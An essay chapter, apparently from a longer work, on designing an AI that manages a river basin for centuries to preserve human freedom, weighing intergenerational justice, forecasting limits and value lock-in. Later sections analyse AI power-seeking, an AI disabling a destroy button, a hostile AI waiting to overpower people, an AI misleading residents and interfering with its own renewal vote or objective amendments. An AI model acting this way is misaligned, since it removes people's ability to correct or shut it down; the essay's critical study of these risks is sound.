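Hardly anyone in Germany had foreseen the outcome, according to *Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*. Parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target to 65%, adding a 2040 target of 88% and moving the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045. In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court similarly found that country's climate law unconstitutional because it had no targets for 2031 to 2049.

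The German judges limited their argument in January 2022, when they rejected complaints against the climate laws of individual German states. The states have no emission budgets of their own, so the judges had nothing to measure the laws against. An AI would have the same problem with groundwater, because it can't tell whether one generation has taken too much until somebody has decided how much must stay in the ground.

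Two new complaints may show whether the argument can be used against single laws. Four young tenants and the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe are challenging a new buildings law (Kirchner 2026, *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*). The law dropped the rule that new heating systems must run on at least 65% renewable energy. On 30 November 2026, BUND, a group that took part in the first case, announced another complaint, arguing that rights to freedom require a rapid exit from coal, oil and gas. Its targets are the buildings law, a law on carbon storage and subsidies for gas power plants (Jendrischik 2026, *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*). Single laws are probably harder to attack, because the state can reply that it will cut emissions elsewhere.

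### Why value freedom that others will have?

Schmidt cites the German case to support what he calls "long-term liberalism". On this view, freedom should be a central goal of laws, policies and social norms, and we should often be particularly concerned with how free people will be in the distant future. He argues that the usual reasons for valuing freedom already apply to later people.

Options are useful even to people who do not yet know what they will want. People need to try several possibilities before they commit to a career or a partner, and without choices they stop feeling in control of their lives. They also learn from other people's experiments. These reasons for valuing freedom apply to people in any generation, and some grow stronger over time. A successful experiment can benefit more people if many generations come after it, and the faster societies change, the less we can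 guess what later people will want.

Concern for later people's freedom can therefore justify restricting the freedom of the living. Schmidt, for example, thinks we should not emit greenhouse gases for minor benefits now if this greatly reduces later people's freedom. But he also considers what he calls the Swamping Objection, that if trillions of people may live after us, even a tiny improvement in their prospects could outweigh everything the living stand to lose. He replies that we could limit what the living may have to give up, and that the two groups' interests seldom conflict that badly.

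### When present and later freedom conflict

Schmidt's first claim, General Convergence, is that people who want freedom in the long term usually have strong reasons to protect it in the near term. Institutions tend to last, so a free society is more likely than a dictatorship to have free successors. Free debate also helps people correct mistakes, while a small elite that controls the economy can use its wealth to gain more power. Schmidt points out that promises of a short dictatorship followed by communist freedom have not turned out well. This is a good argument against an AI suspending people's rights for a century to secure a better future.

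A free press this year makes one more likely next year, but the argument works less well for things that people use up, such as water, because pumping it this year leaves less for next year. Schmidt adds that the best plan for the long term need only be "pretty good" for the living. Perhaps Hold meets that standard, although it halves today's residents' options.

The second claim, Risk Convergence, is that most measures against catastrophes also make living people freer. A catastrophe could happen within their lifetimes, and people are less free if they may not live to use their options. Schmidt cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity faces about a one-in-six risk of catastrophe this century. At that rate, someone with 40 years to live has about a 7% chance of seeing the catastrophe, so even an expensive measure could be worthwhile for them.

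The claim fails when the risk is small and the loss falls on one generation. Suppose the basin's dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of collapsing and killing everyone. Today's residents could rebuild it so that it never collapses, but the work would reduce each resident's power from 4 bits to 3 for life. Their chance of dying in a collapse over the next 40 years is 0.4%, so safety is worth at most 0.016 bits to each of them. The benefit adds up over later generations. If each lasts 40 years, has the same number of people and would have 4 bits per person, the total gain exceeds the loss after 11 of them. An AI that simply added up the bits would make today's residents rebuild the dam.

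Schmidt says only that most measures benefit both living and later people, so this example does not refute him. But an AI that compares thousands of plans will choose the one with the highest score, even if it is unusual. The fact that typical policies benefit both groups therefore gives living people little protection against a powerful AI.

Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that a duty to benefit the far future is easier to accept for institutions than for individuals. We worry less about asking too much of an institution, and institutions can spread the burden across many people. An AI that runs a river basin is more like an institution than an individual, but the residents would still bear the burden of its decisions.

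### Rights, domination and good lives

Some philosophers think certain losses should not go into a sum at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. If forced labour violates a right, an AI with this constraint may not force the residents to rebuild the dam, however many later generations would benefit.

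Side constraints are the most direct answer to the Swamping Objection, but they depend on a list of rights, and Hold does not obviously violate any of them. The residents did not make the groundwater, and Nozick himself accepted a version of John Locke's condition that people who take from a common stock must leave enough for others. Strict constraints could also rule out every plan, since almost any plan has some chance of leading to someone's rights being violated over 300 years. A more practical rule would forbid the AI itself to do certain things to people, such as imprisoning them, and weigh the remaining risks in the usual way.

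Several writers whom Schmidt cites think that seeing freedom as a range of options conflicts too much with our duties to later people. Some of them turn to republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are free when nobody has unchecked power over them. On this view, a slave with a kind master is not free, though he may have many options. By the same reasoning, a limit on pumping removes options but leaves the residents free if they can contest it and vote on it.

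Republicans would object to an AI that gave everyone eight livelihoods but answered to nobody, and a score that counts only options would not reflect this objection. But their view is hard to apply to later generations, because we have power over the people of year 300 whatever we do, and they cannot vote us out. The most we can do is accept limits on how we use that power.

Perfectionists believe that governments should promote good ways of living. If driving a large petrol car adds nothing worthwhile to a life, a ban on such cars does little harm. This view makes many restrictions easier to justify, but the AI would have to judge which lives are good, and opinions about that will probably change a great deal by year 300.

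### Conserving options

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss proposed three principles in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Under the first, conservation of options, each generation should preserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that it does not unduly restrict later people's options for solving their problems and satisfying their own values. People may use up a resource if they develop alternatives. Under the second, each generation should pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it. Under the third, each generation should give all its members fair access to what they have inherited.

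Pump fails the first two principles because it leaves people with salted fields and fewer livelihoods. The third principle applies to how the AI carries out Hold, since saving water by cutting off only the poorest farmers would be unfair. Brown Weiss assigns rights to generations as groups, so those rights do not depend on which individuals are born. Her principles are a proposal for international law and do not by themselves bind any government.

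The United Nations Declaration on Future Generations, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, has more political backing but no legal force. It defines future generations as all those who do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. Governments promised to consider these people's interests in their decisions and to review progress at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that starts in 2028. They also took note of a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations. The declaration doesn't specify how much living people should give up.

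### Rules that a designer could borrow

In *Freedom Is All We Need*, Glisic proposes that an AI should avoid reducing anyone's freedom. If a loss is inevitable, it must bring others a gain that is larger by some multiple. The table applies this rule to the river basin. Each figure is the gain to one group divided by the loss to the other.

| Score for each resident | Changing from Pump to Hold | Changing from Hold to Pump |
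|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 0.5 | 2 |
| Bits | 1 | 1 |
| Minus one divided by the number of options | 2 | 0.5 |

If the required multiple is 1.5, an AI that counts options is allowed to switch from Hold to Pump but not back. An AI that measures freedom in bits isn't allowed to switch in either direction, so the valley keeps whichever plan it already has. With a required multiple of 3, neither switch is allowed under any of the three scores. The rule therefore favours the existing plan, even when that plan is draining the wells.

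It also does not prevent swamping. If Hold protects ten later generations instead of one, the gain in bits is ten times the loss, and with enough generations the gain exceeds any fixed multiple of the loss. To protect the living, a designer would need limits that do not depend on the size of the future. Glisic's ban on harming people is one such limit, and he would also forbid the AI to separate loved ones without their consent. Schmidt's minimum level of freedom for everyone could serve as another. With a minimum of 3.5 bits, the AI could not impose the dam's entire loss of freedom on one generation.

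The German idea of sharing burdens proportionately suggests a different plan for the dam. The residents and the next three generations could each give up a quarter of a bit and do a quarter of the work. If the dam is safe only when the work is finished, spreading the work out adds 120 years of danger, or about a 1.2% chance of collapse. Whether easing the first generation's burden justifies that risk is a value judgement. Following the German example, an elected body would decide in public after the AI had forecast the effects of each plan. The AI would also announce restrictions early, because people lose less freedom when they have time to adapt.

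People would also need somewhere to appeal. The German complainants could go to court before they had suffered any loss, because by 2031 it would have been too late. An appeal against an AI would have to stop an irreversible plan before it starts. Judges find this easier when there is a clear rule to enforce. For example, Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Erfolgreiche Klimaklage gegen Baden-Württemberg* reports that a court ordered the state government to adopt an immediate climate programme because the government had broken the state's own climate law.

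Somebody would have to bring cases on behalf of the people of year 300, which German constitutional law does not allow. Barrett and Schmidt note that some places already have ombudspeople for future generations. Such an official could have the right to challenge the AI's plans, but would need independent forecasters. Otherwise, the main evidence about year 300 would come from the AI.

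## Can a plan that runs for centuries be trusted?

Residents who accept Hold give up half their possible livelihoods because of a forecast for year 300. The forecast could be wrong. Even if the forecast is right, an AI that plans that far ahead may have reasons to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.

### How errors build up

A planning AI usually predicts one step at a time. It uses its prediction for next year as the starting point for predicting the year after, so an early error affects everything that follows. Suppose a is the share of one year's error that carries over to the next, and each year adds a new error e:

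error next year = a × (error this year) + e

The table shows the total if each year adds an error of 1%, always in the same direction.

| Share of the error that carries over | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (a = 0.5) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| All of it (a = 1) | 10% | 100% | 300% |
| All of it, growing by 2% (a = 1.02) | 11% | 312% | about 19,000% |

Random errors partly cancel out. In the middle row, they would typically add up to about 17% after 300 years.

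The top row describes processes that correct themselves. For example, a reservoir overflows when full, so a mistake about this year's rainfall soon stops mattering. Other processes amplify small differences. If an error doubles every year, a measurement accurate to one part in a million is useless after 20 years, and one a million times more accurate stays useful only 20 years longer. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) warns that if human societies amplify small differences like this, nobody may be able to measure the present precisely enough to influence the far future predictably.

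The AI's forecast for the basin would probably be more accurate about some things than others. It might predict quite well how salty the fields will be in year 300 under Pump, but not whether anyone will want to farm them.

### What forecasters have achieved

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts and found that their accuracy declined towards chance for predictions about five years ahead, though Tarsney points out that these were still significantly better than chance. In a 2013 study of technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses.

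Some things are easier to predict than others. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

None of this comes close to 300 years. In a 2019 survey, Luke Muehlhauser counted forecasts of ten years or more as long-term, and found many of them too vague to score properly. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead. An AI may be much better at forecasting than people, but nobody can check a forecast for year 300 until then.

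### Do the effects last?

A plan can also fail because its effects disappear. Tarsney examines this problem as a challenge to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. An improvement to the world makes a lasting difference only if it persists and would not have happened anyway.

Tarsney calls anything that ends the difference an "exogenous nullifying event". Under Hold, a war in year 80 might lead people to drain the wells after all. Under Pump, cheap desalination in year 120 might restore the lost livelihoods. After either event, it no longer matters which plan the AI chose. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that the difference survives to year t is

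e^(−rt)

This works as a discount factor, like the risk that people die out. Under the rule of minus one divided by the number of options, Hold scores best only if r is below about 0.23% a year, so that the difference has at least a 50% chance of lasting 300 years.

Tarsney's own example compares spending $1 million on public health now with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He assumes, very cautiously, that the money lowers this risk over the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. In one of his models, people eventually settle other stars, so the benefits of survival become enormous. According to the published version of the paper, reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value in that model if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

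He concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong for anyone willing to act on tiny chances of astronomical benefits, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those chances. The basin is an easier case because Hold needs roughly even odds over 300 years, which seems possible for something that changes as slowly as deep groundwater.

### Good reasons on both sides

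In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished between simple and complex cluelessness about distant effects. Whether a farmer waters her field in the morning or the evening may change whom she meets, and eventually who is born. Greaves calls this cluelessness simple because nothing suggests that either time leads to a better world. The AI can therefore treat these effects as cancelling out.

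The choice between Pump and Hold is harder. Income from Pump might pay for a university that invents better ways to save water, or it might attract a large population that goes hungry when the wells fail. Under Hold, people might learn to manage water together, or they might end up too poor to survive a long drought. There are specific reasons on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and she doubts that we are justified in treating both sides as equally likely.

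Tarsney assumes that a rational agent can assign every possibility an exact probability, so his models leave this problem out. A planning AI would also use exact probabilities, and its scores could look more certain than they are. Designers could have it repeat the calculation with many defensible sets of probabilities. If Hold scores higher with some sets and Pump with others, the AI should report that it cannot determine which is better.

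### Does uncertainty favour options?

Jacob Cannell sees uncertainty as a reason to make options the objective. In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that human values change over time, so errors in modelling them compound. An AI that accounted for this would treat a very wide range of distant goals as possible, and more power helps with almost all of them.

This is a real advantage, but the value of an option depends on how the world will work, and the AI still has to predict that. In the 1830s, for example, Sweden planted oaks on the island of Visingsö to provide its navy with timber for warships. The trees were ready around 1975, long after navies had started building with steel.

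The Swedish planners correctly predicted how the trees would grow but not what the navy would need. The timber still had other uses, which supports Cannell's argument to some extent. General means such as clean water, knowledge and fertile soil are likely to remain useful even if their original purpose disappears. An AI that tried to preserve narrower options would be guessing at what future generations will need.

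The idea of power may become unclear in unfamiliar conditions. One commenter on Cannell's essay asked how someone would spend a trillion dollars to give a pet turtle as much power as possible, and had no answer. An AI that learned the idea from everyday human examples might have the same difficulty when planning for people whose lives are very different from ours.

### A working week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An AI's 50% time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long humans take to complete software tasks that the AI solves half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

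This figure has risen quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for the leading model in January 2026 and about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for its successor. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

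The trend in time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could actually be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

METR's measure concerns how much work a task contains, not how far into the future its effects reach. At the current pace, it would take about four years to reach tasks containing 300 years of one person's full-time work, which is about 15,000 working weeks, or just under 14 doublings from today's level. But an AI could write a plan for the basin in an afternoon, and the plan could still be wrong about year 300.

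Evidence from tasks that require judgement is more relevant. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that developers find it harder to train models on tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Success in the basin is hard to define and extremely slow to confirm.

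### Why far-sighted agents tend to seek power

Better forecasts would still leave some reason for distrust. Tarsney imagines someone with ordinary human abilities who knows the exact probability of every outcome of every action. That person could write a book of instructions for key people, with enough correct predictions to convince them to follow it. An AI that could reliably forecast the basin for 300 years would similarly have great power over the people living there.

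Turner and colleagues studied whether agents with very different goals would seek such power. Their models had a finite number of states, and the agent always knew where each move led. They assigned a random reward to every state and asked which plan would be best for the agent.

If the agent's discount factor is close enough to 1, the rewards it collects along the way matter little compared with those it gets where it finally settles. In one small grid from a textbook, the agent can settle in any of 11 states, each equally likely to have the highest reward if the goal is random. If one of those states represents being shut down, the best plan avoids shutdown for 10 in 11 random goals, even if that takes complicated preparations. Adding more possible final states brings the share of goals for which the best plan avoids shutdown closer to 1.

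The agent avoids shutdown because staying on lets it reach more places, one of which probably suits its goal better, and not because it has a survival instinct. An agent that considers only the next reward, with a discount factor of 0, does not have this tendency. Turner and colleagues caution that trained agents rarely follow the best possible plan, so their result does not prove that real systems will seek power.

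In 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in the journal *Science* that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They were particularly concerned about agents trained to maximise reward, which might secure it by preventing people from interfering. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a capable agent could recognise the test and behave well. Their definition covers agents that plan in this way whatever their goals, so an AI managing the basin for 300 years would count if it was capable enough.

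### Would a freedom objective be different?

A freedom objective is not a random goal, and an AI pursuing it gains from its own power only if that power helps people. But an AI that expects to help people for centuries has an obvious reason to keep running. Cannell accepts that such an AI would at first seek power for itself, just as a selfish one would. The two would behave differently only later, at a point that depends on how far ahead they plan, so people could not easily tell them apart by what they say or do.

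Cannell expects a helpful AI to hand over its resources eventually. He also thinks people would not need to be able to correct an AI whose objective is right from the start. That is true by definition, but the measures of freedom give different results even for Pump and Hold, so nobody can yet be confident of having the right objective.

Heitzig and Potham describe how their AI could gain power without trying to. If it does research and shares the results, it may understand some that people cannot, and its power may grow faster than theirs. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people also gain power. Their formula doesn't count the AI's own power, so nothing in it discourages a widening gap.

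They also expect that the AI might mislead people about one another. If farmers would share water only when each falsely believed that the others would, the AI might encourage that belief. They suggest penalising differences between people's beliefs and the AI's own model of human behaviour. Without some remedy, the residents could not fully trust what the AI told them about their neighbours.

### A pause button and a destroy button

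Heitzig and Potham also model whether their AI would let people switch it off. A person has y bits of power while the AI is helping and fewer, x bits, while it is not. The AI can enable a pause button, whose effect people can reverse, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because the person can choose whether to press it. At every step, the AI expects the person to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q.

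For most settings, the AI enables the pause button but disables the destroy button, because a pause interrupts its help to people only for a while, whereas destruction ends it forever. In a simulation with y at 100, x at 90 and the AI's discount factor at 0.99, the AI allowed pausing if p was below about 1 in 11, but allowed destruction only if q was very small.

The longer the AI's horizon, the less it tolerates the destroy button. The table uses Heitzig and Potham's formulas with the same x and y, and assumes p is 5%.

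| AI's discount factor per step | Highest q at which the AI enables the destroy button |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.09% |
| 0.999 | 0.009% |

An AI far-sighted enough to protect people in year 300 would therefore accept almost no risk of being destroyed.

The pausing result may also be too optimistic. The proof scores a state in which a person has y bits as −1/y, but Heitzig and Potham's general formula, with the aversion settings at 1, gives −2^(−y). With the general formula, the AI allows pausing only if p is below about

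1 / (2^(y − x) − 1)

If the AI's help is worth 2 bits, the limit is about 1 in 3. If it is worth 10 bits, as in the simulation, the limit falls from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000. So the more heavily people depend on the AI, the less it will let them pause it. The tolerated risk of destruction still falls about tenfold with each row of the table.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such resistance is undesirable, because the AI resists only when doing so increases human power by their measure. But the AI makes that calculation with its own world model. People most need a destroy button when that model or the measure is wrong, and the calculation ignores that possibility.

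The model also assumes that people press the buttons at a fixed rate however the AI behaves, whereas real people would usually have a reason for pressing them. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off, because if they choose to, its plan was probably bad. An AI that forms no view of what people want cannot learn from the button in this way.

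### Planning for its own failure

Designers could build the possibility of failure into the AI's world model. Heitzig and Potham suggest including not only the chance that the AI stops working, but also a small chance at each step that it becomes permanently corrupted and starts trying to minimise human power. The AI would then have a reason to leave people with defences against its later self, probably including a way to destroy it.

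The strength of this protection depends on the annual chance of corruption, which the designers have to choose. At 0.1%, the AI would plan for a 26% chance of being corrupted by year 300. At 0.01%, it would plan for only a 3% chance, and might decide that a destroy button was not worth the risk. Heitzig and Potham have not tested this in their button model.

They also advise against always choosing the highest-scoring action, which may score highest only because of an error in the model. Their AI chooses at random, favouring actions with higher scores. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly:

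probability of an action ∝ 2^(β × its score in bits)

With β at 1, an action that scores 1 bit more than another is twice as likely.

This is a sensible precaution for a single decision, but it can be dangerous when the AI faces the same decision every year. Suppose draining the wells scores 5 bits less than leaving them alone. With β at 1, the AI has a 1 in 33 chance of draining them each year, so it is more likely than not to drain them within 23 years. A higher β prevents this but gives less protection against errors in the model. Designers would need to block irreversible actions separately, or require people to approve them.

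### An AI that can wait

Glisic argues for setting no deadline because an AI with the wrong objective does not age and so could wait. If it has a 95% chance of overpowering people now, it might wait 100 or 500 years to raise that chance to 99% or 99.99%, and by then it might not need to harm them.

One reader replied that a capable AI would not need centuries to build secret bases or make people dependent on it. The reader also thought there would probably be a period when people were no longer dangerous to the AI but still in its way. Glisic answered that the world is too chaotic for any AI to predict exactly, so the last few percentage points could take a long time to gain.

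Waiting 500 years would raise the AI's chance of success from 95% to 99.99%, a relative gain of about 5%. The wait is worthwhile only if the AI discounts the future by less than about 0.01% a year, including any chance that something stops it in the meantime. If people had even a 0.1% chance each year of discovering the wrong objective and correcting it, the AI would do better to act at once. Closer inspection could therefore make a hostile AI act sooner, unless people could also stop it.

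If Glisic is right, a century of good behaviour in the basin would be weak evidence that the AI could be trusted, because an AI waiting for a better moment would behave the same way. People would have to examine how it makes decisions. Cannell suggests testing such systems in isolated simulated worlds and using interpretability tools, which help researchers understand what happens inside a model.

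## Can an AI keep the future open without fixing it?

Even a completely trustworthy AI would apply a definition of freedom, a horizon and a set of weights that one generation chose. If it runs the river basin for 300 years, about twelve generations will live with those choices. A resident in year 200 might think that bits are the wrong measure of freedom and be unable to change it. The general problem is that people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop bad values from becoming permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", in a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022).

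### From ten years in power to permanent control

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) define lock-in by what people can predict. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain moment if its long-run form was uncertain before and only a much smaller range of outcomes is likely afterwards. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research group, MacAskill retells their account of how a government without rivals could make a constitution permanent. It would use artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any mental work that people can:

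1. The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the country, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

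MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

Lock-in could also happen in other ways. Rulers who never age could stay in power, and people who can design the next generation could choose its values. A dictatorship that chose its citizens' values would hardly need surveillance, because none of them would want to rebel.

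A government can gain permanent control in stages. If it is secure for ten years, it can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. A government with a 10% risk in every decade has about a 4% chance of lasting 300 years. But if the risk is 10% in the first decade, and each later term is twice as long as the one before, with half the risk, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

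### Would the effects fade?

Values and regimes have always changed, partly because of death, new inventions, conquest and rulers' mistakes, but advanced AI could weaken all of these. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but still settles in one slot. The effects of an arrangement made now may therefore last, despite the long record of change.

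Hanson doubts that an AI would lock in one set of values. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values change, and that software decays even though it does not age. A power with stable values would also have to take over the world to lock them in, and he doubts that any single AI will gain a large enough lead to do that. He worries more about the remedies, because a central authority strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values could itself become permanent.

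Most of Hanson's examples of drift are institutions that nobody can compare with a stored original. The fourth step in the list above would correct that kind of drift, but it creates a problem for a freedom objective. Engineers in year 300 who want to know whether the basin's AI still protects freedom could ask the original version, but it would divide and count livelihoods as people did in year 0. If the current AI counts them differently, the engineers could not tell from the comparison whether the change is a fault or an improvement.

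### Nineteen years

Long before AI, people argued about whether one generation may bind another. In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it yields without owning it. Jefferson argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, so a generation can bind only itself.

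Jefferson worked out how long a generation lasts from the naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths. He imagined a country where that many people were born each year and died at the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution should last longer.

Jefferson gave the example of a king and his generation who borrow money from Genoa at 5% and spend it on food and drink. Under the loan's terms, they pay no interest for 19 years, but afterwards the country must pay 12⅝% of the original sum every year forever, because the unpaid interest has been added to the debt. Jefferson thought the next generation would owe nothing.

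He also rejected the reply that later people are free because they can repeal old laws. Factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal, so a law that expires is easier to manage than one that needs repealing.

In his February 1790 reply to Jefferson, Madison objected that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Some debts also benefit the unborn, such as those taken on to repel an invasion. Madison's condition was that later people should not have to pay more than they received.

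Madison had practical objections too. A government that expired on a fixed date would lose the respect that comes with age, and there might be a gap before the next one. Property would lose value as the date approached. He preferred to assume that people consent to the laws they inherit unless they object. But he still wanted legislators to keep Jefferson's principle in mind, as a check on unjust burdens.

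Jefferson's principle seems to count against Pump, which uses up what later generations would live on, but it also counts against a permanent ban on pumping. Madison's test favours Hold, because each generation after the first gives up only what earlier ones gave up for it. His idea of silent consent is less convincing when an AI makes the rules, because silence is evidence of consent only if people understand the rules and can object. Jefferson's doubts about repeal also apply more strongly to an AI, since it might disable the controls people would need to replace it.

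The figure of 19 years depends on how long people live. If medicine extended the average life to the 1,400 years that Bostrom considers, and the yearly risk of death were constant, half of all adults would live another 970 years. By Jefferson's reasoning, their laws could bind newcomers for just as long.

### An objective with an expiry date

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill cites Jefferson and proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. They could also lapse after a set amount of computation, which may make sense if AIs speed up change. His example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it under interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and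 brought those into force four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date makes long plans less reliable. If the basin's residents have to renew Hold every 20 years, it needs 14 renewals to reach year 300. If each renewal has a 95% chance of success, Hold has only a 49% chance of lasting that long, just below the 50% it needs under the rule of minus one divided by the number of options. If each renewal has a 99% chance, Hold's chance of reaching year 300 is 87%.

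The AI's horizon also matters. An AI that counts only the 20 years of its own term will choose Pump, while one that looks further ahead has a reason to influence the renewal vote, or to dismantle the pumps before anyone can vote to use them. The satellites could not interfere in Intelsat's negotiations, but an AI could interfere in its own renewal, so designers would have to forbid such interference separately.

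### Putting off what nobody can undo

People can also keep the future open by delaying irreversible steps. MacAskill is particularly concerned about claims on space, since almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Handing them out on a first-come basis would favour whoever was strongest at the time, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

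Keeping the future open could matter soon after AI begins to speed up technology. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. He suggests a treaty clause that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Other limits might apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

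Little is lost by waiting if the resources stay where they are. Glisic notes in *Freedom Is All We Need* that only a few star systems might drift out of an AI's reach over several centuries. The larger danger is that someone breaks the agreement. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without a war. MacAskill hopes that countries able to watch each other would keep to the limits, since each could respond if another cheated. If that failed, someone would have to enforce the limits, which brings back Hanson's worry about central authorities.

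A delay also takes options away from everyone who lives through it. Without an end date, it could become another way of saving options that nobody ever gets to use.

### Who may amend the objective?

Designers could let each generation amend the objective's horizon and weights instead of letting the objective expire, but the AI may have a reason to prevent this. Glisic assumes that an AI would not want to rewrite its own objective, and the basin example shows why. Suppose the AI gives every year equal weight and has chosen Hold. If the residents propose a discount factor that would make it switch to Pump, the AI would count the amendment as a loss, because it judges the switch by its present weights.

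The AI could instead score each period by whatever weights people have chosen by then. But that would give it a reason to steer them towards weights that are easy to satisfy. It seems safer to have an amendment procedure that works without the AI's cooperation.

Who controls the procedure also matters. MacAskill expects that, by default, the board of the project that builds a superintelligent AI would have the final say over changes to the AI's constitution. He would prefer several countries to build it together, or one country with power widely distributed. Jefferson would give the decision to a majority of living adults, but those adults gain from giving later generations less weight.

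Glisic suggests limiting how quickly people can change their stated priorities, because societies overreact to events. A large majority could override the limit. A stricter rule might let a simple majority raise the weight given to later people but require two-thirds to lower it. That would protect people in year 300, but the weights would tend to rise over time. During a severe drought, just over a third of the residents could stop the others from using the reserve.

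In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, Jefferson wrote that each new majority may change its laws and institutions as it likes, and that nothing is unchangeable except "the inherent and unalienable rights of man". His principle that a generation can bind only itself suggests that no generation may abolish the next one's power to amend. A designer could require every amendment to be as easy to reverse as it was to pass. This requirement would have to be permanent, but it would fix far less than a definition of freedom would.

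The power to amend would not be enough, though. If a generation votes for Pump, its successors can reverse the vote, but the wells will still be dry. And if a generation designs its children to approve of everything it did, they will never use their power to amend. So there also need to be separate limits on irreversible actions, probably including some on designing people.

### One objective or several?

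Glisic wants every superintelligent AI to have the same objective, and would give them the power to stop anyone from creating one with a different objective. They might eliminate any AI that refused to reveal its source code. This proposal follows from his argument that even an AI with a wrong objective would wait if it had no rivals. Glisic accepts that "we only get one shot" at choosing the objective.

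This nearly meets the conditions for a permanent constitution, with a fixed goal, the means to enforce it and a ban on disloyal machines. Glisic's objective is more flexible than most, because it follows what people say about their own values and how free they feel. But if that method turned out to be wrong, people could not build another AI to correct it, however long the first one waited.

The alternative is to keep several objectives in use. Each district of the basin could have an AI that measures freedom differently, and residents could compare the results and move. MacAskill similarly suggests that military AI should come from several suppliers, to make it harder for a small group to seize power.

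Competing objectives cause trouble when they govern a shared resource. If one district follows Hold and its neighbour follows Pump, the water the first saves flows underground to the second's wells. Variety in objectives therefore suits schools and farming methods better than groundwater.

A single AI could also use several measures at once. Suppose it may take an irreversible step only if that step scores higher on all three of the basin's rules. Pump scores higher on only one, so the AI stays with Hold. Hold doesn't have to pass this test, because people can still pump later. The requirement protects the future against a mistake in any one measure, but today's residents have to wait until all three rules favor pumping, which may never happen.

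### Losing options without a decision

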